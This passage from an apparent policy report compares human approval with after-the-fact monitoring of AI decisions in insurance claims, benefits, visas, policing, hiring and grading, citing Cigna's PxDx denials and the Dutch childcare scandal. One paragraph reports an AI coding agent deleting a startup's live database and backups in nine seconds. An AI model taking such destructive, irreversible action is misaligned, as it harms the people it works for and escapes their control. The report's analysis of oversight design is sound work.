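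As with credit, the AI Act classes AI used for risk assessment and pricing in individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk from December 2027. It requires effective oversight but doesn't specify the kind of review. If the insurer uses health data, the GDPR's stricter conditions for sensitive data also apply. Where the law leaves the choice open, having an underwriter approve refusals is a judgement rather than a legal requirement.

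Motor insurance, home insurance and claims handling in general are not on the AI Act's list. Guidance for these uses comes from the *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed to national supervisors to clarify what existing insurance law requires when insurers use AI. Its framework includes human oversight, fairness, record-keeping and explainability. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the opinion as imposing no single model and recommending measures that match the risk. The opinion therefore doesn't require claims staff to approve denials, but a supervisor could reasonably ask an insurer to explain why no one reviews them before they are issued.

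### Paying claims and denying them

Monitoring is enough when software pays small claims in full, provided that staff regularly examine a sample of payments for fraud and error. If the software wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses a little money and can tighten its checks. Monitoring is not enough for reduced payments, because they are partial denials.

A wrongful denial leaves the customer with the bill, and in health insurance it may also stop the treatment. Some US states therefore reserve certain denials for clinicians. In California, only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse a request for care as medically unnecessary. The state's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that AI or other software may not itself deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. The clinician must consider the patient's own history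 and circumstances. State insurance law generally does not reach health plans that US employers fund themselves. For claims outside such laws, whether to require human approval of denials is a matter of judgement.

The Californian rule concerns medical judgement, so software may still handle clerical problems. It can return a claim that lacks a code so that the doctor's office can complete it. But an insurer that treats a mismatched code as proof that the patient did not need the test is making a medical judgement.

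### Cigna's denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") that checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures it would accept for particular conditions. If the codes on a claim matched the list, the software paid it. If they did not, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who could sign the denial. On paper, this is a good design because payment is automatic and refusals need human approval.

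In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

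The reason was largely cost. Former executives said that the usual review of a denial, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay claims for inexpensive tests. In 2014, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, despite "a negative customer experience". That is roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing each denial properly would probably have cost more than that, so Cigna could profit from these denials only if its doctors hardly reviewed them.

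One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objected that his case was a poor basis for the story, but expressed little doubt that insurers deny claims they ought to pay.

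### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payment for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports Cigna's account that the system covered about 50 services, that a doctor received no more than 50 claims at a time and reviewed them individually, and that doctors' offices could correct a code and resubmit. Cigna also said the reviews took place after treatment, so a denial affected payment and did not prevent care. In a statement read during an interview carried by OPB, the company added that patients who used in-network doctors should face no extra cost.

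A congressional committee asked Cigna for its records, and two bodies that accredit health insurers opened investigations. In July 2023, patients sued in California. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approved a denial.

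Even if Cigna is right about the time, the review it describes has a weakness, because the doctor sees roughly what the software saw. The doctor can confirm that the codes do not match but cannot tell whether the patient needed the test. More time per claim would not have helped much without the patient's records.

The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm and signed the denials. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In his view, nobody could reasonably read the promise as letting an algorithm decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California's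 rule on clinicians, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can hardly even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He also found that PxDx had not reviewed the insurance claims of three of the six patients, because they did not answer Cigna's evidence on this. Those three could not pursue the legal claims about the algorithm. The remaining case is about how Cigna reached its denials, since an insurer can reach a denial in a way the plan forbids even if the denial is correct under the plan's terms.

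That case is still going on. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut. On 30 October, the patients asked the California court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The trial was scheduled for November 2027.

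The ruling is already a warning to firms choosing a form of review today. The Cigna doctors were in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because no denial went out without their approval. But that approval didn't protect patients if the doctors read nothing, and it didn't persuade the judge. Reviewers need time, information and authority for their approval to be meaningful. If an insurer lacks the resources to read a claim properly, it should probably pay the claim.

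### Are automated denials acceptable if people can appeal?

Insurers have a serious argument for automation. Software pays straightforward claims at once and leaves medical directors more time for complicated ones. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that having doctors review every rejection would mean hiring many more of them and raise the cost of medicine. He also said that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. On this view, people can focus on reviewing the cases that patients appeal, which gives patients a way to challenge the software's mistakes.

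The argument depends on people appealing when the insurer is wrong. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the insurer's incentive: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" Van Terheyden had medical training and still needed two rounds and several months to recover $350. Somebody who is ill or doesn't understand the letter may just pay the bill.

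Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people, suggest how much an appeal system can miss. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, these plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore reversed a little over 300,000 denials, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. If more than about 11% of the unchallenged denials were also wrong, the appeals missed more mistakes than they corrected.

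The true error rate can't be determined from these numbers. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because their doctor sends better records the second time. The figures also include denials that involved no algorithm. But an insurer can't assume that the unchallenged denials were right. A manager who monitored the system by its appeals would see a low appeal rate and might conclude that customers were satisfied.

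Appeals protect patients least when they need care immediately. Gene Lokken, aged 91, was in rehabilitation with a fractured leg and ankle when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after about 19 days. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is suing, alleging that the insurer relied on nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient should need, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that internal documents set a target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and that those who missed it risked discipline. Such reviewers are under pressure to agree with the software, even if they have formal authority to overrule it.

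Appeals work better as an addition to approval than as a substitute for it. A firm can rely mainly on appeals where the sum is small, the customer will certainly notice the mistake and a correction fully undoes the harm, as with a held card payment. Denied care and refused life cover do not meet those conditions, and neither does a report to the authorities, which the customer usually never hears about.

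### Which uses need approval and which parts staff may monitor

"Judgement" in the table means that the likely harm supports the conclusion, but no law or sector rule in the row requires it. Every suggestion in the last column is a judgement.

| Use | Why monitoring alone fails | Source and its force | Parts that staff may monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing credit to a person | The lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid | GDPR Article 22: law, with exceptions. AI Act: effective oversight, law from December 2027. Singapore: supervisory guidelines, in phases to October 2028. Approval elsewhere: judgement | Offers within fixed limits |
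| Closing an account | The customer may miss wages and rent before anyone hears an explanation | GDPR Article 22: law, with exceptions. EU anti-money-laundering regulation: law from July 2027. Elsewhere: judgement | Holds on single payments |
| Reporting a customer to the authorities | The customer does not know and cannot object | Judgement | Alerts and the collection of evidence |
| Holding a suspicious payment | It does not fail if analysts review holds promptly | Judgement, in line with Kandikatla and Radeljić on fraud detection | The hold itself, with a deadline |
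| Refusing life or health cover, or pricing it out of reach | The refusal may follow the applicant to other insurers | AI Act: effective oversight, law from December 2027. GDPR Article 22: law, stricter for health data. Approval elsewhere: judgement | Quotations from a table that an actuary has approved |
| Denying a health claim as medically unnecessary | Patients may go without care, and few appeal | California's clinician rule and SB 1120: law for the plans they cover. Elsewhere: judgement | Requests for missing codes or documents |
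| Denying other claims | A low appeal rate can hide wrong denials | GDPR Article 22: law if the effect is significant, with exceptions. EIOPA: guidance to supervisors, with no fixed kind of review. Otherwise: judgement | Sorting claims and flagging possible fraud |
| Paying a small claim in full | It does not fail, because the insurer bears the cost of an error | Judgement | The payment, with regular sampling |

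## Public-authority and other rights-sensitive uses that need approval first

People dealing with the state can't go elsewhere, as a customer turned down by one insurer can. This applies whether they have lost child benefit, need a visa, dispute a tax bill or are being held in a police cell. Authorities also generally owe people reasons for a decision against them, which an official can't give if all they know is an AI system's score.

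Most of these decisions can be appealed, but a tenant whose benefit stops in March may lose the flat before a tribunal hears the case in September, and an appeal cannot undo a night in custody. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution recognising that people should be able to request timely human review of automated decisions that could significantly affect their rights. Such a review protects only people who request it and can wait for the result, so a human reviewer should approve an adverse decision before it takes effect.

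### Benefits, tax and migration

In benefits work, the step that most needs approval is suspending a payment, which may not look like a decision. If software flags a claim and the payment stops "pending investigation", the family has no money on payday even though nobody has found against it. A caseworker should approve the suspension as well as any final refusal. The EDPS advises fail-safe oversight for high-risk processing, and a sensible fail-safe here would be to keep paying until a person has decided.

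Tax offices can leave more to software, because much of a tax bill is arithmetic on figures that employers and taxpayers have already reported. German law lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments unless there is reason for an official to examine the individual case, such as an explanation the taxpayer has written in a free-text field on the return. A person should approve anything that rests on suspicion or guesswork, such as an estimate of undeclared income, a fraud penalty or an order to seize wages.

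A visa refusal can keep a grandparent from being at a grandchild's birth, and an asylum refusal can send somebody back to danger. Applicants abroad may also struggle to find a lawyer or attend a hearing. An officer should make these refusals, even if software handles much of the file.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Having an official examine suspicious cases is not enough if the official can't judge them properly. The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the amount later. From 2013 it scored applications with a risk model trained on earlier cases. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, while low-scoring ones were generally approved automatically.

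Officials were supposed to review the model's score before any action was taken against a family, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no information about why the model had given a high score. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

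Once a family was under suspicion, the authority could stop its payments and demand earlier ones back. It read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, says the authority wrongly demanded money from more than 20,000 parents, and the Dutch government has since recognised more than 40,000 victims. Over a thousand children of affected families went into care, though it is unclear how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

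In August 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families, about three years after it had stopped their payments. Many parents had appealed by then, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice and criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later.

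It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and they did not need the model's scores to do so. The harsh reading of the law then harmed families in the same way, however they had come under suspicion.

The model was also much simpler than today's AI. It turned a fixed set of facts into a number and could not read a parent's letter or write one. A current language model could ask for the missing receipt. It could also give the official a fluent but mistaken account of why a family looked suspicious, which might be harder to dismiss than a score alone.

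Even so, the affair could happen again with a far more capable system if the procedures around it stayed the same. Families already looked suspect when their files reached officials, who could not tell why, and almost any irregularity led to the same ruinous demand. An approver in a benefits office needs to see the reasons for each flag and have enough authority to keep the correction proportionate to the mistake.

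### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has an unusually clear rule on when an official must make the decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, although it is a policy and not a statute. It assigns each system one of four impact levels, which determines whether a human must make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025.

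The table combines the directive with the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of those amendments. The score ranges come from the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that sets the level.

| Level | Likely impact | Score | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
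| I | Little or none; brief and easy to reverse | 0–25% | The system; staff check its quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The system; staff check its quality and can override it | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | High; hard to reverse and possibly lasting | 51–75% | A human, with defined human involvement before that | Deputy head of the department |
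| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | 76–100% | A human, with defined human involvement before that | Treasury Board |

The line between levels II and III was already in the 2023 text, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, describes the rule the same way. The wording on overrides and assistant deputy ministers comes from the draft, so a department should check it against the adopted directive.

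A department may therefore choose monitoring at levels I and II, but needs approval at levels III and IV. Under the draft, humans at levels III and IV must review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, so a signature alone would not comply. Departments must also record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. When a department uses a system at level II or above to deny a benefit, it must tell the person the main factors behind the output and how officers used that output.

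Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making still applies when an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers tools that only score, summarise or recommend, such as those that filter résumés, recommend that an officer deny a benefit, or use face recognition to pick people out for extra scrutiny. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the directive may extend to AI agents. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems, nor does it bind the provinces, which run most schools and welfare programmes.

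The scoring is the weak part. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and only 60 of those points concern the decision and its impact. A system that scored the maximum on those questions and zero on the rest would reach 36%, which is level II. This is unlikely, because a system with severe effects usually also scores points elsewhere, such as for its use of personal data. Still, the data questions can contribute 55 points, nearly as many as the questions about the decision and its impact.

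Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for measures such as consultation and data quality, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points would fall from 56% to 48%, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is instructed to pick the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, this makes a system look safer, whereas SAFE AI tells teams to choose the higher tier when in doubt. A careful department would treat its level as a minimum and require approval anyway if a wrong decision could leave someone without income or liberty.

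### US federal rules for high-impact AI

US agencies have more freedom to choose. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) has a single category, high-impact AI. Mondaq quotes its definition, which covers outputs that are "a principal basis" for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects. ML Strategies, a policy consultancy, lists access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment among the areas affected.

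According to a summary in the National Law Review, agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, train staff, provide safeguards for human intervention and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. As summarised, these duties do not determine who makes the final decision, so an agency could apparently let software stop a payment and rely on monitoring and appeals, unless another law required more.

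Sometimes another law requires review before a decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they end welfare payments that a person depends on to live. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to require a full hearing before officials stopped disability benefits, partly because people losing those benefits were likely to be less desperate in the meantime. The hardship a person is likely to face before a mistake is corrected is also a good reason to choose approval over monitoring.

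The memorandum requires agencies to stop using any AI system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied. Several, including the Labor and State Departments, had met the requirements, but others were still working on them or had reclassified some of their uses. Reclassifying a use may be correct, but it can also let an agency meet the deadline without changing how anyone reviews the output. The Office of Management and Budget states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an affected person would need another legal ground to challenge the agency.

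### Automating only the favourable decisions

Many authorities would like software to make favorable decisions and officials to make the rest. Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), already works largely this way. Its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes how the department began using analytics to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and added a model for all other countries in 2022. The models also approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

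In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the government's impact assessment of this system and found that only officers may refuse an application. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, two other tools give final approval themselves in some cases. One handles electronic travel authorisations and the other emergency travel for people fleeing Ukraine.

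IRCC rated the visa system at level II, so the directive would also allow the software to refuse people. IRCC chose to be stricter and reserve refusals for officers. The case for automating only approvals is the same as for paying insurance claims automatically. A wrong approval seldom hurts the applicant, and officers have more time for difficult files.

When software approves some applications automatically and officers decide the rest, fairness depends on who gets the automatic approval. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 applicants, 900 of whom qualify. Suppose the software correctly approves 800 people in the first group but only 400 in the second, perhaps because the second group's documents are less familiar. That leaves officers to decide the applications of 100 qualified people in the first group and 500 in the second. If they wrongly refuse 5% of these people, 5 are refused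 in the first group and 25 in the second.

The second group has five times as many wrong refusals, although the software refused nobody and the officers treated both groups equally. If the officers correctly refuse everyone who doesn't qualify, the overall refusal rates are 10.5% and 12.5%. A supervisor could easily mistake that gap for a difference between the applicants.

Officers might also become suspicious of files that reach them undecided. IRCC tries to prevent this by not showing them the sorting rules or the system's analysis, but an officer who sees that eligibility is still open might guess that the software found something odd. Human refusals can also be superficial. Since 2018 IRCC has used Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that condenses applications, and immigration lawyers have complained about generic refusals that seem unconnected to the evidence.

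Those who don't get an automatic approval also wait longer, and a long wait can do as much harm as a refusal. Das and colleagues read online discussions in which applicants tried to guess the criteria and compared delays. One wrote that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390. Another wanted her parents with her when she gave birth. These posts are not a representative sample and don't establish that the sorting caused any delay. But the impact assessment rated the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications. That reasoning doesn't account for the people still waiting.

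Britain's Home Office defended a visa-sorting tool by saying that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. Campaigners alleged that the tool discriminated by nationality, and the Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court heard the case.

Automating favourable decisions is defensible if the authority treats sorting the files as a decision that affects people. It should compare automatic approvals and waiting times across groups, and limit how long files that aren't approved automatically can wait. It could also send officers a random share of the easy files, so that being sent to an officer doesn't in itself make anyone look suspect.

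Automatic approval doesn't work when people compete for a fixed number of places, because approving one person shuts out another. It is also risky when the authority can later reclaim what it paid. The Dutch parents received favourable decisions before the ruinous ones. If an authority pays automatically, it should normally bear the cost of its own mistakes, and a person should approve any demand for repayment.

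### Police, courts and biometric matches

EU police forces follow a data protection directive instead of the GDPR. The directive prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal or similarly significant effects unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Even with such a law, an officer should approve an arrest, and a judge should decide on detention. The AI Act classes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble states that a human must make the final decision. Court staff can reasonably monitor software that transcribes hearings, schedules cases or removes names from judgments.

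Article 14(5) contains the AI Act's most explicit approval rule, which covers remote biometric identification. These systems identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

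The rule covers private deployers as well as public ones. If a shop could lawfully use face recognition to look for banned customers, two people would have to confirm a match before staff confronted anyone. The rule does not cover systems that only check that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo.

EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A police force cannot grant itself the exception, and the other oversight duties still apply. But the exception is available to authorities that can arrest or deport people, and a second check may matter most for those decisions. Urgency is the best argument for the exception, for example when police are looking for an abducted child. Officers could start searching nearby at once and leave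 the second check until just before they detain anyone.

Two people can also make the same mistake. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Software had matched a blurred security image to his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only footage of the theft had then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based solely on face recognition, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from it.

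The AI Act's preamble suggests that recording the two separate verifications in the system's log could be enough, so two hurried confirmations might satisfy the letter of the rule. It would be safer for the second person to judge the images without knowing the first person's answer, and for somebody to look for evidence outside the image, such as where the suspect was at the time.

### Hiring, work and schooling

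The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and puts forward ten candidates. The manager glances at the list and invites them all. Nobody looks at the other 490 applicants, and as with refused loans, the employer never learns which rejections were mistakes.

The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 restricts. Spending two minutes on each of the 490 CVs would take about 16 hours, which is a lot for one vacancy but possible. The employer can reduce the work by letting software reject people who lack a licence the job legally requires, after giving them a chance to correct the record. It could also use the scores only to decide which CVs to read first.

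Dismissal is more urgent, because the worker loses an income they already depend on. According to the compliance company Dastra, Uber was fined €824,990,000 in 2026 over automated decisions against drivers, including deactivating accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings without any real human intervention. A platform may need to suspend a driver at once after a report of violence, but a person should review the suspension within hours. A low rating is not an emergency, so a person can review the case before the platform acts.

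Pupils cannot easily change schools mid-year, and a wrong grade can make them lose a university place. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical model, much simpler than present AI, to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. The model lowered about 39% of the grades, and the government abandoned the results four days after publishing them. By then, some students had already lost the university places they wanted.

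A teacher can let software mark practice exercises and review the results later. But a person who knows the pupil's work should approve final grades and any accusation of cheating, and an admissions officer should approve any rejection of an applicant.

### Which uses need approval and which parts staff may monitor

"Judgement" has the same meaning as in the finance and insurance table, and again covers every suggestion in the last column.

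| Use | Why monitoring alone fails | Source and its force | Parts that staff may monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping, refusing or reclaiming a benefit | The family may lose its income or home before an appeal | Canada's directive: binding on federal departments at levels III and IV. GDPR Article 22: law, with exceptions. US memorandum: oversight binding on agencies, with no fixed kind of review. Elsewhere: judgement | Full payments; requests for missing documents |
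| Tax penalties, estimates and seizures | The money may be gone before the taxpayer can explain | GDPR Article 22: law, with exceptions. Elsewhere: judgement | Bills calculated from reported figures |
| Refusing a visa or asylum | The applicant may be in danger or miss the reason for travelling | Canada's directive: binding at levels III and IV. IRCC at level II: its own practice. GDPR Article 22: law, with exceptions. Elsewhere: judgement | Routine approvals, with comparisons across groups |
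| Arresting or charging someone | Nobody can give back lost liberty | EU police data directive: law, unless another law authorises automation. Elsewhere: judgement | Searches of records that an officer then checks |
| Court decisions | The person may be in custody before an appeal | AI Act: effective oversight, law from December 2027; its preamble calls for a human final decision. Approval elsewhere: judgement | Transcripts and scheduling |
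| Acting on a remote biometric match | Staff or police may confront the wrong person within minutes | AI Act Article 14(5): law from December 2027, with exceptions. Elsewhere: judgement | Searches whose results stay with trained staff |
| Rejecting a job applicant or dismissing a worker | The employer never learns which rejections were wrong, and a dismissed worker loses pay at once | GDPR Article 22: law, with exceptions. Canada's directive: binding for federal jobs at levels III and IV. Elsewhere: judgement | Interview scheduling; checks for a required licence |
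| Final grades, school places and accusations of cheating | Places go to others before an appeal | GDPR Article 22: law if the effect is significant, with exceptions. AI Act: effective oversight, law from December 2027. Approval elsewhere: judgement | Marking of practice work |

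## Comparing harm and cost where either kind of review is allowed

Many uses of AI don't need human approval under a law, a sector rule or a sound recommendation. The aid office's tool might tell people when their appointment is and by what date they must register. Neither message decides a claim, so the office may let the tool send both while a caseworker monitors, or have a caseworker approve each one. A family given the wrong appointment time wastes a bus journey, while one given the wrong deadline could lose several weeks of aid. The office has to decide whether either mistake is bad enough to justify reading every message before it is sent.

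### Whether a monitor can act in time

Monitoring can prevent harm only if the monitor can notice an error and act on it before the output takes effect. This test comes before any calculation, because a monitor who is always too late prevents no harm, however little the monitoring costs.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after giving its driver almost no time to react. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified the pedestrian for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A driver watching the road might have braked without a warning, but a driver who relies on alerts has only the time left after the alert to react.

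Software can do damage almost as quickly. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* covers PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder said an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026.

Both cases fail the time test, but they need different remedies because a deletion can wait for approval and an emergency stop can't. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the cloud provider's interface let one command erase everything without asking for confirmation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions when an agent can do something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking after the agent has acted as "notification rather than control".

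The time needed to notice an error includes the time before anybody looks. Suppose each message waits ten minutes before it goes out, and a caseworker checks the queue every half hour. Even if the caseworker spots and stops bad messages instantly, two thirds of them will go out before the next check. The office should therefore apply the test to the longest gap between checks, including lunch breaks and nights.

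A monitor who doesn't stop a message before it is sent may still be able to undo some of the harm. If the office notices the next morning that it gave a wrong deadline, it can send a correction before the real deadline passes. PocketOS still had a usable backup from three months earlier, and its staff rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This recovered part of the loss but took a great deal of work.

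### A simple model of the choice

The model below is original to this comparison, and nobody has tested it. The values are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of outputs that are wrong | 2% |
| H | Harm done by one error | to be found |
| a | Share of errors an approver catches | 60% |
| s | Share of outputs a monitor sees | 10% |
| m | Share of errors the monitor catches among those | 60% |
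| u | Share of the harm that can still be undone by then | 50% |
| r | Cost of one review | $4 |
| w | Cost of delay per output under approval | $1 |

Under approval, the average output costs eH(1 − a) in harm from missed errors, plus r for the review and w for the wait. Under monitoring, it costs eH(1 − smu) in harm, plus rs for the few reviews that take place. Approval is therefore worth it when

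eH(a − smu) > r(1 − s) + w

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents per output. The right side is the extra cost of approval, which comes from the delay and the reviews a monitor would have skipped.

In the example, monitoring prevents 3% of the harm (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5), while approval prevents 60%. The difference of 57 percentage points, multiplied by the 2% error rate, is 0.0114. Dividing the extra cost of approval, $4.60 per output, by 0.0114 gives a break-even harm of about $404 per error. The office should therefore monitor messages about appointment times if a wrong time costs a family $30, and have a caseworker approve messages about deadlines if a wrong deadline costs $600.

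The closest published rule is in Lonkar (2026), *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, which compares reviewing an output with accepting it unread. Under this rule, review is worthwhile only if the probability that the output is correct is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. The two rules agree if nobody monitors and delay causes no loss. Lonkar lists queueing delay among the things a fuller model may need.

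### Which numbers matter most

If approvers catch 10% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even harm rises from $404 to about $3,290. Approval would then be a poor way to protect families from the wrong deadline, even though the office's written procedure would be the same.

Delay can matter nearly as much. If delaying each message costs $20, the break-even is about $2,070. An organisation can sometimes reduce this cost while still requiring approval. For agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests holding only the steps that depend on the unapproved action and letting the rest continue.

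Whether the harm can be undone makes little difference here. If none of it could be undone, the break-even cost of an error would fall only to about $383, because a monitor who sees one message in ten finds few errors to undo. Reversibility matters more when monitors see most of the outputs. If they read every message after it is sent, switching to approval adds delay but no extra reading, and is worthwhile once an error costs about $167.

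Reviewers sometimes change outputs that were right, which the model has so far ignored. Since 98% of the outputs are right, even a low rate of such mistakes adds up. Suppose approvers spoil 0.5% of the correct messages, and a spoiled message does as much harm as an ordinary error. In every 1,000 messages they then correct 12 and spoil about 5, which raises the break-even from $404 to about $708. If they catch only 10% of errors, they correct 2 messages and spoil about 5, so approval does more harm than good however serious the errors are. Monitors would spoil about a tenth as many messages as approvers because they read a tenth as many. Counting these would lower the $708 to about $658, but approval would still do more harm than good in the second case.

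When errors are serious, a result like the second one is a reason to fix the approval process, because monitoring that prevents 3% of the harm is hardly an acceptable alternative.

### How a better AI system changes the reviewer

An organisation that buys a more accurate model can't change only the error rate in the formula. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) analyses a worker who checks AI drafts for exactly as long as it is worthwhile. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that escapes takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

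Above that point, a worker who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, so the same 0.85% of drafts reach the people who rely on them with errors. By Lijo's formula, when 2% of drafts are wrong, the worker spends about 4.3 minutes on each draft and catches 58% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, the worker spends 50 seconds on each and catches 15%.

This is a theoretical result, and Lijo tested related predictions only on AI reviewers. When an AI reviewer was told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but they also have limits that the model lacks. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent or reviewers are short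 of time. An organisation should therefore measure its catch rate again after each upgrade, for instance with seeded errors.

The cost of a review depends on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts copying fields from documents, where checking takes much less work than copying, with tasks that rely on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Full review can leave a worthwhile saving in the first kind of task but not the second. If a caseworker needs twenty minutes to check an assessment that takes twenty-five to write, the office should consider writing it without AI. The formula does not include that option.

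### Sending only some cases to a person

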